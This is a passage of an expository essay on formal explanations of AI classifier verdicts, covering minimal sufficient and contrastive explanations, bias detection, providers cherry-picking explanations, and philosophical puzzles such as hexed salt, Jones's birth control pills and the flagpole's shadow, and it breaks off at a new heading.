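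Suppose action A beats action B by 5, 3 and 1 on three kinds of reward, and loses by 4 and 2 on two others. The explanation is the smallest set of A's advantages whose total is greater than its total loss of 6. The software adds advantages from the largest down until they outweigh the losses. The 5 alone is not enough, but 5 + 3 = 8 is, so the explanation is {5, 3}. The 1 cannot replace the 3, because 5 + 1 only equals the losses.

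A user might then ask why the 5 was not enough. The software removes the smallest advantage from the explanation, which leaves 5, and looks for the smallest set of losses that exceeds it. Both losses are needed, since 4 is less than 5 but 4 + 2 = 6 is more. A user who sees {5, 3} and {4, 2} can check the whole argument by mental arithmetic.

This explanation is easy to find because the items add up, as they do in linear and additive models, so sorting them by size shows which to use first. But the guarantee covers a narrower range than Lisa's, because it holds the losses at their estimated values and assumes only that the advantage left out is not negative. An earlier method assumed the worst about every item it left out, which gave a stronger guarantee but longer explanations. If action A is better on every count, there are no losses to outweigh, so the explanation is empty.

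The explanation is also only as accurate as the estimates it is calculated from. In a small grid world with gold and treasure, Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a system with an existing method called HRA. The system reached the square next to the treasure and then kept walking into a wall. The separate estimates showed that HRA had learned the value of gold as if the system could fetch the gold and still come back for the treasure, although the system's own behaviour would never bring it the gold. An explanation built from those estimates would have been minimal and sufficient, but wrong about what the system was going to achieve. They use a different learning method, and proved that its separate estimates become correct when the system can store a value for every situation and action in a table. They have no such proof for the neural networks that larger problems require.

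## Choosing among several minimal explanations

The deletion algorithm explained Lisa's admission by her good grades and exam pass, {G, E}, only because it tested her home town before her exam result. In the other order, it returns {G, R}, which explains her admission by her good grades and rich home town. Both explanations are minimal and have two premises, so even a preference for short explanations doesn't settle which one the admissions officer should see. The officer might well sign after reading the first but question the decision after reading the second.

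Many verdicts have far more than two minimal sufficient explanations. Suppose a scholarship requires, in each of 20 subjects, either an exam pass or a teacher's recommendation, and one candidate has both in every subject. A minimal sufficient explanation of the award lists one of the two for each subject, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, all equally short. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, proved that even for decision trees the number of smallest sufficient explanations can grow exponentially. For one image of a handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient explanations of a tree's verdict, some of them very different.

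### What one explanation can prove about bias

Suppose sex and home town are protected features, which should not influence admission. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. They call a classifier biased if it would make a biased decision about at least one possible applicant. Two of their theorems connect these definitions to minimal sufficient explanations.

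By Theorem 4, a decision is biased exactly when every one of its minimal sufficient explanations contains a protected feature. Lisa's explanation {G, E} contains none. Her grades and exam result guarantee admission whatever her sex or home town, so the decision is not biased. Conversely, if no change to the protected features could reverse a decision, then the unprotected features are sufficient together, and deleting the superfluous ones leaves a minimal explanation without any protected feature.

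A single explanation like {G, E} is therefore enough to show that the decision is unbiased, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is biased. A system that admitted everyone with good grades and an exam pass, and nobody else, would be unbiased and would give the same explanation for Lisa.

According to Theorem 5, a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a minimal sufficient explanation that contains a protected feature. Lisa's {G, R}, good grades and a rich home town, is such an explanation. Because it is minimal, good grades alone do not guarantee admission, so the system must refuse some applicant who has them. That applicant cannot come from a rich home town, since the two features together guarantee admission, and would be admitted if their home town were rich and nothing else changed. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of Nancy and Heather, both women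 with good grades who failed the exam. Only Heather comes from a rich home town, and the system admits only her. An auditor could prove from this one explanation of Lisa's admission that a pair like Nancy and Heather exists, without seeing either application.

However, {G, R} does not show that the decision about Lisa was biased, and in fact that decision was unbiased. Bob, by contrast, has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich home town. His minimal explanations are {G, M} and {G, R}. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision to admit him is biased. An officer who sees only {G, R} cannot tell whether the case is like Lisa's or like Bob's. Changing one protected feature at a time would not reveal the difference either, because the system would still admit Bob if he were a woman from a rich town or a man from a poorer one. It would refuse him only if he were a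 woman from a poorer town.

### Summarising all the explanations

Darwiche and Hirth's main remedy is the complete reason, which joins all the minimal sufficient explanations with "or". Lisa's is "(G and E) or (G and R)", which simplifies to

G and (E or R)

and Bob's is "G and (M or R)". The simplification loses nothing, because software can recover every minimal explanation from the shorter formula. It also gives a quick test for bias: treat the unprotected facts as settled and see whether anything remains to be satisfied. With Lisa's grades and exam settled, her formula is true wherever she comes from. With Bob's grades settled, "M or R" remains, so the decision about him depends on protected features.

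The complete reason can be short even when there are very many explanations. For the scholarship, it consists of 20 brackets, one per subject, each containing "exam pass or recommendation". Darwiche and Hirth compute it by first translating the classifier into a special kind of logic circuit. The time needed then grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit, however many explanations there are. The translation is the difficult part. It works for some common classifiers, including some types of neural network, but the circuit may be too large to be useful.

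They also define a kind of sentence that an officer might find easier to use than a formula. For example, the system would admit Lisa *even if* she had failed the exam, *because* she has good grades and comes from a rich home town. They allow a plain "because" only when a verdict has a single minimal sufficient explanation. Lisa's verdict has more than one, so by this standard an officer may not say that the system admitted her "because" of her grades and exam pass.

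A simpler summary lists only the features that appear in every minimal explanation, which Darwiche and Hirth call necessary. When the verdict and features are all yes-or-no, changing any one necessary feature alone reverses the verdict. Good grades are the only necessary feature for both Lisa and Bob. Bob's sex and home town each appear in only one of his two explanations, so an officer who saw only the necessary features would miss the bias.

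Audemard and colleagues also identify the relevant features, which appear in at least one minimal explanation. Lisa's relevant features are her grades, exam result and home town. By Theorem 5, if a relevant feature is protected, the classifier is biased. For decision trees, software can find both the necessary and the relevant features in polynomial time, even when listing all the explanations is infeasible. An auditor can therefore check a decision tree's verdict for this sign of bias without reading any explanations.

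### Asking what would change the verdict

A contrastive explanation shows why the system reached one verdict and not another by giving a minimal set of features that, if changed, could alter the verdict. Lisa's verdict has two such explanations. One is {G}, because the system would have refused her if her grades had been poor. The other is {E, R}, because it would have refused her if she had both failed the exam and come from a poorer town, but not if only one of these had been true.

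Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that minimal sufficient explanations and contrastive explanations determine each other. Every minimal sufficient explanation contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and no feature that could be dropped while keeping this true. Lisa's contrastive explanations are {G} and {E, R}, so her minimal sufficient explanations combine G with either E or R, giving {G, E} and {G, R}. In the other direction, the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from both {G, E} and {G, R} are {G} and {E, R}, her contrastive explanations.

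This is the hitting-set idea from the search for smallest explanations, where a sufficient set has to rule out every way of reaching a different verdict. Ignatiev and colleagues used it in an algorithm that lists all explanations of both kinds. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, showed that the complete reason also contains both kinds. For example, in "G and (E or R)", the parts joined by "and" are the contrastive explanations.

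Contrastive explanations are better suited to proving that a decision is biased. Bob's are {G} and {M, R}. The second proves bias because it consists entirely of protected features, so changing only those features can reverse the decision. A single well-chosen explanation can therefore be enough to prove that a decision is biased, if it is contrastive, or unbiased, if it is minimal sufficient.

There can also be far fewer contrastive explanations. The scholarship candidate has only 20, one for each subject, and Audemard and colleagues showed that software can find all the contrastive explanations of a decision tree's verdict in polynomial time. But if the scholarship went to anyone with both an exam pass and a recommendation in at least one subject, the same candidate would have 20 minimal sufficient explanations and about a million contrastive ones.

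When features have more than two values, a contrastive explanation can be vague about what has to change. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, describe a classifier that judges Susan, who is over 55 and overweight and has blood type A, susceptible to a disease. One contrastive explanation is her weight and blood type, but only three of the six ways of changing both would alter the verdict. Ji and Darwiche therefore let a single condition in an explanation cover several values. Changing Susan's blood type to O and her weight to anything other than overweight always alters the verdict. This also improves minimal sufficient explanations. "55 or older, with blood type A or B" guarantees the verdict and shows that having type A in particular did not matter.

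In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) ask which explanations of this general kind suit people best, and compare two forms. A "necessary reason" is a set of facts about the actual case, and changing those facts in any way would change the verdict. Their "sufficient reason" is a set of new facts that would change the verdict if they were true, so it is not a minimal sufficient explanation. In their example, a classifier recommends the beach on any hot day. "It was hot" is a necessary reason for recommending the beach, while "if it had been mild" and "if it had been freezing" are sufficient reasons against it.

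They derive five types of explanation from nine desirable properties, or axioms, and prove that no explanation type can have all nine. For instance, no method can always provide an explanation, mention only facts about the actual case, and guarantee that any change to those facts alters the classifier's output. The classifier recommends the cinema when it is freezing and the friend likes reading. Some changes to the temperature, the activity or both would alter that recommendation, but others would not, so there is no necessary reason, which would require every change to alter it.

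Amgoud and Cooper cite research showing that people prefer concise explanations, and conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to suit people better. One necessary reason covers every possible change to a fact, while sufficient reasons list the changes separately. In the beach example, they count one necessary reason and eight sufficient ones, though six of the eight only add an activity to "mild" or "freezing".

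I find this argument plausible for yes-or-no features, where the minimal necessary reasons are the contrastive explanations. The argument is weaker for quantities such as income. If a bank refuses someone who earns $20,000, their income alone cannot be a necessary reason, because the bank would also refuse them at $10,000. The explanation "You would have got the loan with $35,000" takes longer to compute but is much more useful to the applicant. Amgoud and Cooper did not test their conclusion on people or compare necessary reasons with explanations like {G, E}.

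### Who makes the choice

The organisation that runs an AI system usually also produces the explanations, and may prefer some to others. A university that wanted to hide the bias in its classifier could have the deletion algorithm test protected features first. The algorithm would then drop them all whenever the decision was unbiased. The officer would read {G, E} for Lisa and a similarly innocent explanation for every other applicant whose decision did not depend on a protected feature, and all these explanations would be correct.

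An honest university might choose the same order because it is an ideal check on individual decisions. Any protected feature that remains in the explanation proves that the decision is biased. The order alone therefore doesn't show the university's motive.

Theorem 4 does limit what a dishonest university can hide. A biased decision has no innocent explanation, so no choice of order can produce one. For Bob, the university could only choose whether to mention his sex or his home town. Contrastive explanations offer less protection. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a lender tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned more and worked two years longer. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender doesn't mention this, although it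 had claimed to prefer explanations that change fewer features. Every minimal sufficient explanation of Alice's refusal would have had to mention her gender, since changing her gender alone reverses the decision.

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not come first under the provider's own ranking, and they tested whether an auditor could detect it. In one test, the provider avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming only to prefer those that changed the fewest features. An auditor with the provider's code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but among the first 100, eight explanations were worse than the best available. Detection is harder when the auditor does not know the random settings. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average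 than those from an unrestricted search, so comparing the number of changes would not have exposed the provider in those runs. A provider can also look at the candidates first and then announce a reasonable criterion that favours the one it prefers.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues more broadly that explanations produced after the fact are so ambiguous that a provider with a stake in the outcome can devise ones nobody can contest. The provider can influence these explanations through the choice of explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and sometimes the reference data. Formal explanations limit this freedom, because an outsider with access to the model can check whether a set is sufficient and minimal. The provider can still choose among the sets that pass.

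Even an honest choice among minimal explanations can mislead. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are over the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model asked to explain the refusal mentions only the assets. This explanation is true, minimal and sufficient, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home. An overseer who found a mistake in the assets figure and reversed the decision would be wrong for the same reason. The contrastive explanation, which includes both the assets and the home, would have prevented both errors.

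The problem was very common in the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V adapted from benefit rules and software access controls. In six of them, when a refusal had several reasons, addressing only one was almost never enough to reverse it. The exception was a system whose reasons shared a feature. Across 20 language models, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason mentioned nothing the applicant could change to reverse the refusal. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified these explanations no better than chance.

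### The cost of showing everything

A defender of minimal sufficient explanations can reply that the overseer should receive all of them, or the complete reason, rather than just one, so that the provider has nothing left to select. This fully answers the objection in Lisa's case. The statement "good grades, and either an exam pass or a rich home town" is barely longer than either explanation alone and includes everything that both of them prove.

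Listing every minimal explanation does not work for the handwritten digit, because reading them at one per second would take about 15,000 years. Audemard and colleagues concede that with so many, the complete reason "can hardly be considered as intelligible". For neural networks, computing all the explanations is also a serious obstacle.

Using larger premises can shorten the list. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) replace pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". Their software lists the minimal sets of concepts for each image, then counts how often each set occurs across a collection. A few short sets explained most of the images. To keep the checks fast, they assume that if the model still gives its original output with some concepts erased, restoring one of them won't change that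 output. Erasing one concept can also disturb others, so the guarantee is weaker than the one for Lisa.

Complete explanations have much smaller drawbacks when the rules are explicit. When Arunkumar V told language models to name every rule behind a refusal, all 14 openly available models with substantial room for improvement did better. The smaller models' explanations grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6. Full disclosure has another drawback in computer security, where an attacker can use a list of every reason for refusal to probe a system's defences, but this risk doesn't arise when a person is refused food assistance.

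If the provider can't show every minimal explanation, it can at least give up its freedom to choose among them. Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards. For the deletion algorithm, that would mean publishing the order of the features before any cases come in, so that an auditor could rerun it and get the same explanation. The auditor could also ask for two explanations of each verdict, one from testing protected features first and one from testing them last. For Lisa, these would be {G, E}, which shows that the verdict can be explained without the protected feature R, and {G, R}, which shows that the classifier is nonetheless sensitive to R. The second run can miss a protected feature that another order would have kept.

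## Checking that the premises are relevant

An officer who reads that the system admitted Lisa because of her grades and exam pass will assume that both facts contributed to the decision. Minimality doesn't guarantee this, because the deletion algorithm only removes premises the proof doesn't need, and a premise can be necessary to a proof and still have no bearing on why the conclusion is true. In the 1960s philosophers collected such proofs as objections to the deductive-nomological model, and minimality rules out some of them but not all.

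### Hexed salt

In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon gives a version of an example about why a sample of table salt dissolved in water. The proposed explanation is that a person in a funny hat had waved a wand over the salt and mumbled nonsense syllables, and that all salt hexed in this way dissolves in water. This generalization is true because all salt dissolves. The deduction is valid and needs the generalization as a premise, so it meets Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, but the hexing doesn't explain why the salt dissolved.

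The deletion algorithm handles this case well if it receives three separate facts: the sample is salt, it is hexed, and it is in water. Salt in water dissolves with or without the hex, so the algorithm deletes the second fact and keeps the other two.

The same explanation can be written as two sentences, "All hexed salt dissolves in water" and "This is hexed salt in water". Neither sentence entails the conclusion without the other, so the pair is minimal even though it still includes the irrelevant hexing. The algorithm can't remove the hexing because it deletes only whole premises, and both premises also contain information the proof needs. Whether a set is minimal therefore depends on how someone has divided the information into premises.

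Formal explanation avoids half of this problem because it uses the system's complete decision rule as its law, so nobody can substitute a needlessly narrow one like the law about hexed salt. But the premises about the case can still be needlessly narrow, depending on how the features are defined. Suppose an admissions system stores the exam result as "passed at a private school", "passed at a state school" or "failed", and treats both kinds of pass alike. A minimal explanation of an admission could then be "passed at a private school, and good grades", and the officer might well wrongly suspect favouritism. Ji and Darwiche's explanations, in which one condition can cover several values, would give "passed at either kind of school" instead.

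Separate features are not always enough either. Suppose the software accounts for dependencies between features, including the fact that the person in the hat only hexes salt. Then "hexed and in water" guarantees that the sample dissolves, because anything hexed must be salt. Removing either fact would lose the guarantee, so if the algorithm first tests whether it can drop "salt", it will return an explanation that mentions the hex and leaves out the salt.

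### The man who takes birth control pills

Salmon's other example is harder to repair. John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills for a year and has not become pregnant. Any man who regularly takes the pill will avoid pregnancy, so the deduction is sound, but it doesn't explain why Jones isn't pregnant. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) points out that the deduction could still make the outcome less surprising to someone who knows what the pill does but doesn't know whether men can get pregnant.

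Write P for taking the pill and M for being male, and suppose for simplicity that the pill never fails. A person avoids pregnancy if

P or M

Both premises are true of Jones, and {P} and {M} each guarantee the outcome. Each set contains one premise, and the outcome isn't guaranteed without any premises, so both sets are minimal and equally short. The pill still counts as a minimal sufficient explanation, even though the features are separate and the law is complete.

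Salmon's remedy was to replace deduction with statistical relevance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a fact C is relevant to an outcome B within a group A when

Pr(B given A and C) ≠ Pr(B given A)

The probability of pregnancy is 0 both among men who take the pill and among men in general, so the pill is irrelevant for men. For women, the pill is relevant because the two probabilities differ, as long as some women don't take it. Salmon concluded that good explanations and good arguments have to meet different standards, because "irrelevancies [are] harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

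The result depends on the choice of group, however. Among people who take a pill that never fails, the probability of pregnancy is 0 for the men and 0 for everyone, so in this group being male makes no difference. Salmon's full model divides the whole population into classes, rather than starting from a hand-picked group. The classes have different probabilities of the outcome, and no further fact would split a class into parts with different probabilities. With a perfect pill, the only two classes are women who don't take it and everyone else. Jones belongs to the second class, which is "P or M" again.

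Real pills occasionally fail, which breaks the tie because sex then makes a small difference among people who take the pill, while the pill still makes none among men. The tie remains for a classifier that computes exactly "P or M". Lisa's exam pass and home town are tied in the same way.

An auditor can apply Salmon's test to ordinary records without access to the model, so it is useful for a first check. But the test cannot show what causes what, because different causal structures can produce the same probabilities.

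### Explaining anything with anything

In the examples so far, the irrelevant premise concerned the salt or the man, but it can be about something else entirely. For example, we can take any truth, such as "Paris is in France", and add "If Paris is in France, the system admits Lisa". In standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so this one is true because the system does admit Lisa. The two premises together entail that the system admits Lisa, and neither does so alone, so this worthless explanation counts as sound and minimal.

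Hempel and Oppenheim noticed a version of this problem. Their example, which Salmon describes in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, "explains" the snow on Mount Everest by the law that all metals conduct heat well. The law implies that if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well. The other premise is that if this statement about the Eiffel Tower is true, Mount Everest is snowcapped. Nobody could confirm that premise without first confirming that there is snow on Everest. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore added a condition to their formal definition. Some set of simple facts, compatible with the theory, must be enough to verify the particular premises without also verifying the conclusion. A simple fact is about whether an individual has a certain property or stands in a certain relation to another.

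The condition was too weak. Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved several theorems showing, roughly, that relations of explainability still hold between almost any theory and almost any particular fact. Salmon illustrates their method by starting from "Everyone is imperfect" and arriving at "Hempel is male":

1. If everyone is imperfect, the following law is also true: for any two people, either the first is imperfect or, if the second is a philosopher, the second is male.
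2. Add a particular premise: if the philosopher W. V. Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male. This is true because Hempel is male.
3. Suppose Quine is imperfect. Then the particular premise implies that Hempel is male.
4. Suppose Quine is not imperfect. Then, by the law, Hempel is male if he is a philosopher. If he is not a philosopher, he is male by the particular premise.

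Hempel is male in every case, so the conclusion follows. The explanation also satisfies the added condition, because "Quine is not imperfect" and "Hempel is a philosopher" would together verify the particular premise but don't by themselves imply anything about Hempel's sex. Requiring minimality doesn't rule the explanation out, because the proof needs both the law and the particular premise.

Salmon notes that the explanation uses a consequence of "Everyone is imperfect", not the theory itself. This distinction helps little, because the law of diminishing marginal utility of money yields, by the same method, a theory that "explains" the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

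In *Explanation Revisited* (1961), published in the same journal issue, Kaplan identified the mistake. Hempel and Oppenheim had required only that suitable verifying facts be possible, when they should have required them to be true. If everyone is imperfect, "Quine is not imperfect" is false and can't verify anything.

Kaplan also proved that the loophole turns false explanations into acceptable ones. For example, the system admits everyone who has good grades and is male, but Lisa is a woman, so "Lisa has good grades and is male" is false. The statement "Either Lisa has good grades and is male, or the system admits her" is still true, because the system does admit her. Combined with the rule, this statement entails that the system admits her. The original definition would therefore accept an explanation of a woman's admission that relies on a rule about men.

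Kaplan's repair restricts what can serve as a premise. In a direct explanation, the particular premises must be simple facts, all of them true, joined only by "and". The conclusion must follow from them together with the theory, but not from them alone. It must itself be a simple fact, or several joined by "or". A theory explains more complicated facts if they follow from facts it explains directly. Kaplan proved that this definition has three properties that seem reasonable to demand:

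- Whatever a theory explains, any stronger theory that implies it also explains.
- If a theory explains some particular facts, it also explains any particular fact that follows from them.
- In at least some languages, a theory can explain some truths and not others.

The original definition lacks the first two.

Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. As Salmon describes it, one rewrites the particular premises as a list of "or" statements, none of which may follow from the fact to be explained. The premise about Quine becomes "Quine is not imperfect or Hempel is male" and "Hempel is a philosopher or Hempel is male". Both follow from "Hempel is male", so Kim's rule excludes them. Salmon regarded such defects as a matter for "technical tinkering". Morgan (1970), in *Kim on Deductive Explanation*, showed that a very similar trick defeats the original definition even with Kim's conditions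 added.

### The reply from formal explanation

Researchers in formal explanation can answer that none of these tricks works against their explanations, because the premises can only be features of the input with their actual values. "If Paris is in France, the system admits Lisa" is not a feature of an application, and neither is any statement of the form "this or that". In effect they have adopted Kaplan's repair. The decision rule is the theory, the premises are simple true facts about the applicant, and the verdict follows from the two together but not from the facts alone.

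This reply works as long as the restriction holds, but the restriction doesn't hold when an explanation consists of sentences. For example, an explanation might consist of these two sentences: "This application met the requirements for approval. The system approves every application that meets them." Together they guarantee the verdict, and neither is superfluous, but an officer learns nothing from them.

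They can also defend {P}. A classifier that computes "P or M" does respond to the pill, since its output for a woman changes when she stops taking it. More generally, when the features can vary independently, every premise in a minimal set makes a difference to the verdict in at least one possible case. Without that premise, the others don't guarantee the verdict, so some possible case satisfies them but gets a different verdict. Adding the missing premise to that case restores the original verdict.

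That is useful, and it excludes the hex, but the premise may matter only in cases very unlike the one the overseer is looking at. Suppose the classifier is a decision tree that checks sex first. If the person is male, it outputs "no pregnancy" and stops; otherwise it checks whether the person takes the pill. It never checks this for Jones. Yet if the deletion algorithm tests the premise about sex first, it will drop that premise and return {P}. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev complained that paths through a tree contain too much, but here the minimal explanation contains a premise that isn't on the path at all.

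Whether this matters depends on the question. {P} is a correct statement of what guarantees the classifier's output, but it is wrong as an account of how the classifier reached its output for Jones or of why Jones isn't pregnant.

### Adding causal conditions

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation in terms of causes instead of deduction. In their causal models, each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Researchers call this an intervention.

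An explanation in this sense is relative to the situations that a person considers possible. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, state the conditions compactly:

- The event to be explained occurs in all of these situations.
- Wherever the premises are true, they are a cause of the event.
- No smaller set of the premises meets the causal condition.
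- The premises are true in some of the situations and false in others, so the person doesn't already know them.

Halpern and Pearl's main example is a forest fire after two arsonists each drop a match. If either match was enough to burn down the forest, each arsonist alone explains the fire. If both matches were needed, only the two arsonists together explain it, because naming one would start a search for the accomplice. "The first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" fails because the sneeze is superfluous, much like the hex when it is a separate premise.

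An officer who has Lisa's file already knows her grades and exam result, so the condition about what the person already knows oddly prevents either from being part of an explanation for that officer. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. For example, someone who knows that a lung cancer patient worked with asbestos may need to hear how asbestos causes cancer. Similarly, the officer may mainly need to hear which facts in the file the system uses.

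All this relies on a definition of "cause". The obvious test, whether the event would have happened anyway, fails when two causes are each enough to produce it. Harding and colleagues imagine Alice, who got a tan in sunny Rome but also visited a tanning salon. She would have been tanned without the salon, but it still seems to be one of the causes. Many definitions therefore also consider what would happen if other facts were different. If Alice had not gone to Rome, the salon would have determined whether she got a tan.

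Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a later version of the definition to AI. Premises that are true in at least one of the situations under consideration explain a verdict if they meet three conditions:

- Setting the premises to their stated values guarantees the verdict in every situation.
- Wherever the premises and the verdict hold, at least one premise is part of an actual cause of the verdict.
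- No smaller set of the premises meets both of these conditions.

Here, an actual cause is a minimal set of facts that, if changed, would have changed the verdict, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Without the condition about causes, this is a minimal sufficient explanation.

For many classifiers, that condition makes no difference. Chockler and Halpern proved that it holds automatically if the features don't influence one another, can occur in every combination, and include everything that directly affects the verdict, and if some combination would produce a different verdict. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves a matching result for classifiers with independent features. Over all possible inputs to such a classifier, causal explanations and minimal sufficient explanations are the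 same sets, so {P} and {M} both meet the condition.

Chockler and Halpern consider this the right result. In their example, three people can vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win, so each vote for the candidate explains the victory by itself. A stricter definition, which Mothilal and colleagues had used, would accept only all three votes together. Chockler and Halpern object that a cat's ears and nose are a good explanation of why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat", even if its tail and hind paws would also have been enough. That is reasonable for someone curious about a photograph, but an officer deciding whether to reverse a refusal needs to know every ground for it, as in the public housing case.

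### When the causal condition makes a difference

The causal condition starts to matter when the model includes steps between the features and the verdict. Chockler and Halpern use a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. "Billy threw a rock" guarantees that the bottle shatters, and it is minimal, even though his rock never touched the bottle. The causal model has a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle, and Billy's hits only if he throws and Suzy's misses. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still shatters without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

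The decision tree that classified Jones has the same structure. Add a variable for whether the question about the pill decides the output, which happens only if the person takes the pill and is not male:

pill decides = P and not M

no pregnancy = M or pill decides

For Jones, the pill does not determine the output. If we hold that fact fixed and change his sex, the output changes, so being male is a cause. Changing only whether he takes the pill has no effect, and the pill is not part of any larger cause. {P} therefore fails the relevance check and {M} passes. The biology is similar, since the pill works mainly by preventing ovulation and Jones does not ovulate.

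Interventions also handle the case where someone hexes only salt. "Hexed and in water" was sufficient for dissolving because everything hexed within the permitted range was salt. But if we set "hexed" by hand for a sample of sand, the sample is still sand and does not dissolve. "Hexed and in water" therefore no longer guarantees dissolving, and the hex is dropped from the explanation.

These results all depend on having the right causal model. For a decision tree, the software can read the steps off the tree. For photographs there is usually nothing comparable, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that no current method seems to handle causal connections between pixels. Finding causes and explanations of this kind can also take too much computation. Eiter and Lukasiewicz describe the problem as intractable in general, although they found restricted classes of models, including some tree-shaped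 ones, in which a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

Even with the causal condition, an explanation can include irrelevant premises if it only has to make the verdict highly probable rather than guarantee it. The risk is greatest when one verdict is very common. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a system examines brain scans for tumours. Almost nobody in a typical population has a tumour, so almost every scan in which a given pixel has a certain value is clear. That single pixel could then count as a very good explanation of "no tumour". To prevent this, they would calculate the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and require the explanation to hold with near certainty. The explanation would then have to cover all the most likely tumour sites. A radiologist explaining the same verdict to a colleague might also point to the most suspicious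 regions and say why each is harmless.

### Testing a premise

An overseer who can submit altered cases to the system can test whether a premise is relevant without building a causal model. The overseer changes the premise and keeps the other known grounds for the verdict fixed. If the verdict changes, the premise made a difference in this case. If it doesn't, another ground may be keeping the verdict the same, so the overseer removes that ground and tests the premise again without it.

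| Premise | Change it alone | Switch off the other ground first |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa's good grades | Refused | Not needed |
| Lisa's exam pass | Still admitted | Refused, if she comes from a poorer town |
| Jones's pill, for the classifier "P or M" | Still "no pregnancy" | Output changes, if Jones is a woman |
| The hex on the salt | Still dissolves | No other ground to switch off |

Lisa's exam pass and Jones's pill are each a backup, which matters only if the other ground in its case is missing. An officer who knows this and discovers that Lisa's exam result was a clerical error can tell that correcting it won't change the recommendation.

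If changing a premise changes a deterministic system's verdict, the system responds to that premise. An unchanged verdict is much weaker evidence that the premise is irrelevant, because the verdict may have another ground that the overseer doesn't know about. If all three people in Chockler and Halpern's election voted for the candidate, someone who knew of only two of the votes could switch one off, change the other, and wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

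For images, software can do the altering. Kelly and Chockler's program covers part of a photograph and records how the classifier labels the rest. It needs no access to the model's internals and took about six seconds per image on one widely used network. When the program covered the pixels in a photograph of a colobus monkey that were both sufficient and necessary for that label, the network changed its label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The network had used those pixels, mostly around the muzzle, to identify the kind of monkey, but the rest of the picture was enough to identify it as a monkey.

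The background also matters. When the program masked all but a small patch of another photograph, the network labeled it "ladybug". With a few more pixels uncovered, the network labeled it "newt". An overseer who tests a premise against only one background can therefore get a misleading answer.

The deletion algorithm could supply a suitable background with almost no extra computation. It keeps a premise only when it finds a case that shares the other remaining facts but gets a different verdict. Software normally discards this case but could show it to the officer next to the premise. The officer would then see the woman from a poorer town whom the system refused next to "passed the exam", and could notice that she and Lisa also differ in home town.

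## Checking that the premises are causes and not symptoms

Even when every premise is relevant to the outcome, a deduction can run backwards, from an effect to its cause. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a flagpole and its shadow. Light travels in straight lines, so on level ground

shadow = height ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines entail the length of the shadow, and they also explain it. The same law and angle let us deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow. That deduction is just as sound, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow.

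Minimality doesn't distinguish the two deductions, since each needs both of its facts about the case. The shadow is also relevant, unlike the hexing of the salt, because a surveyor could use it to work out the pole's height correctly. It is excellent evidence of the height but doesn't cause it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon's diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel could not simply adopt this answer, because he wanted to account for causes in terms of laws, and the law about shadows holds equally well in both directions. Salmon later proposed a physical way to identify causal processes. On his view, a moving car is a causal process because a dent in it travels along with it. The car's shadow is not, because if someone changes its shape at one point, the change disappears as the shadow moves on.

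### A tower built for its shadow

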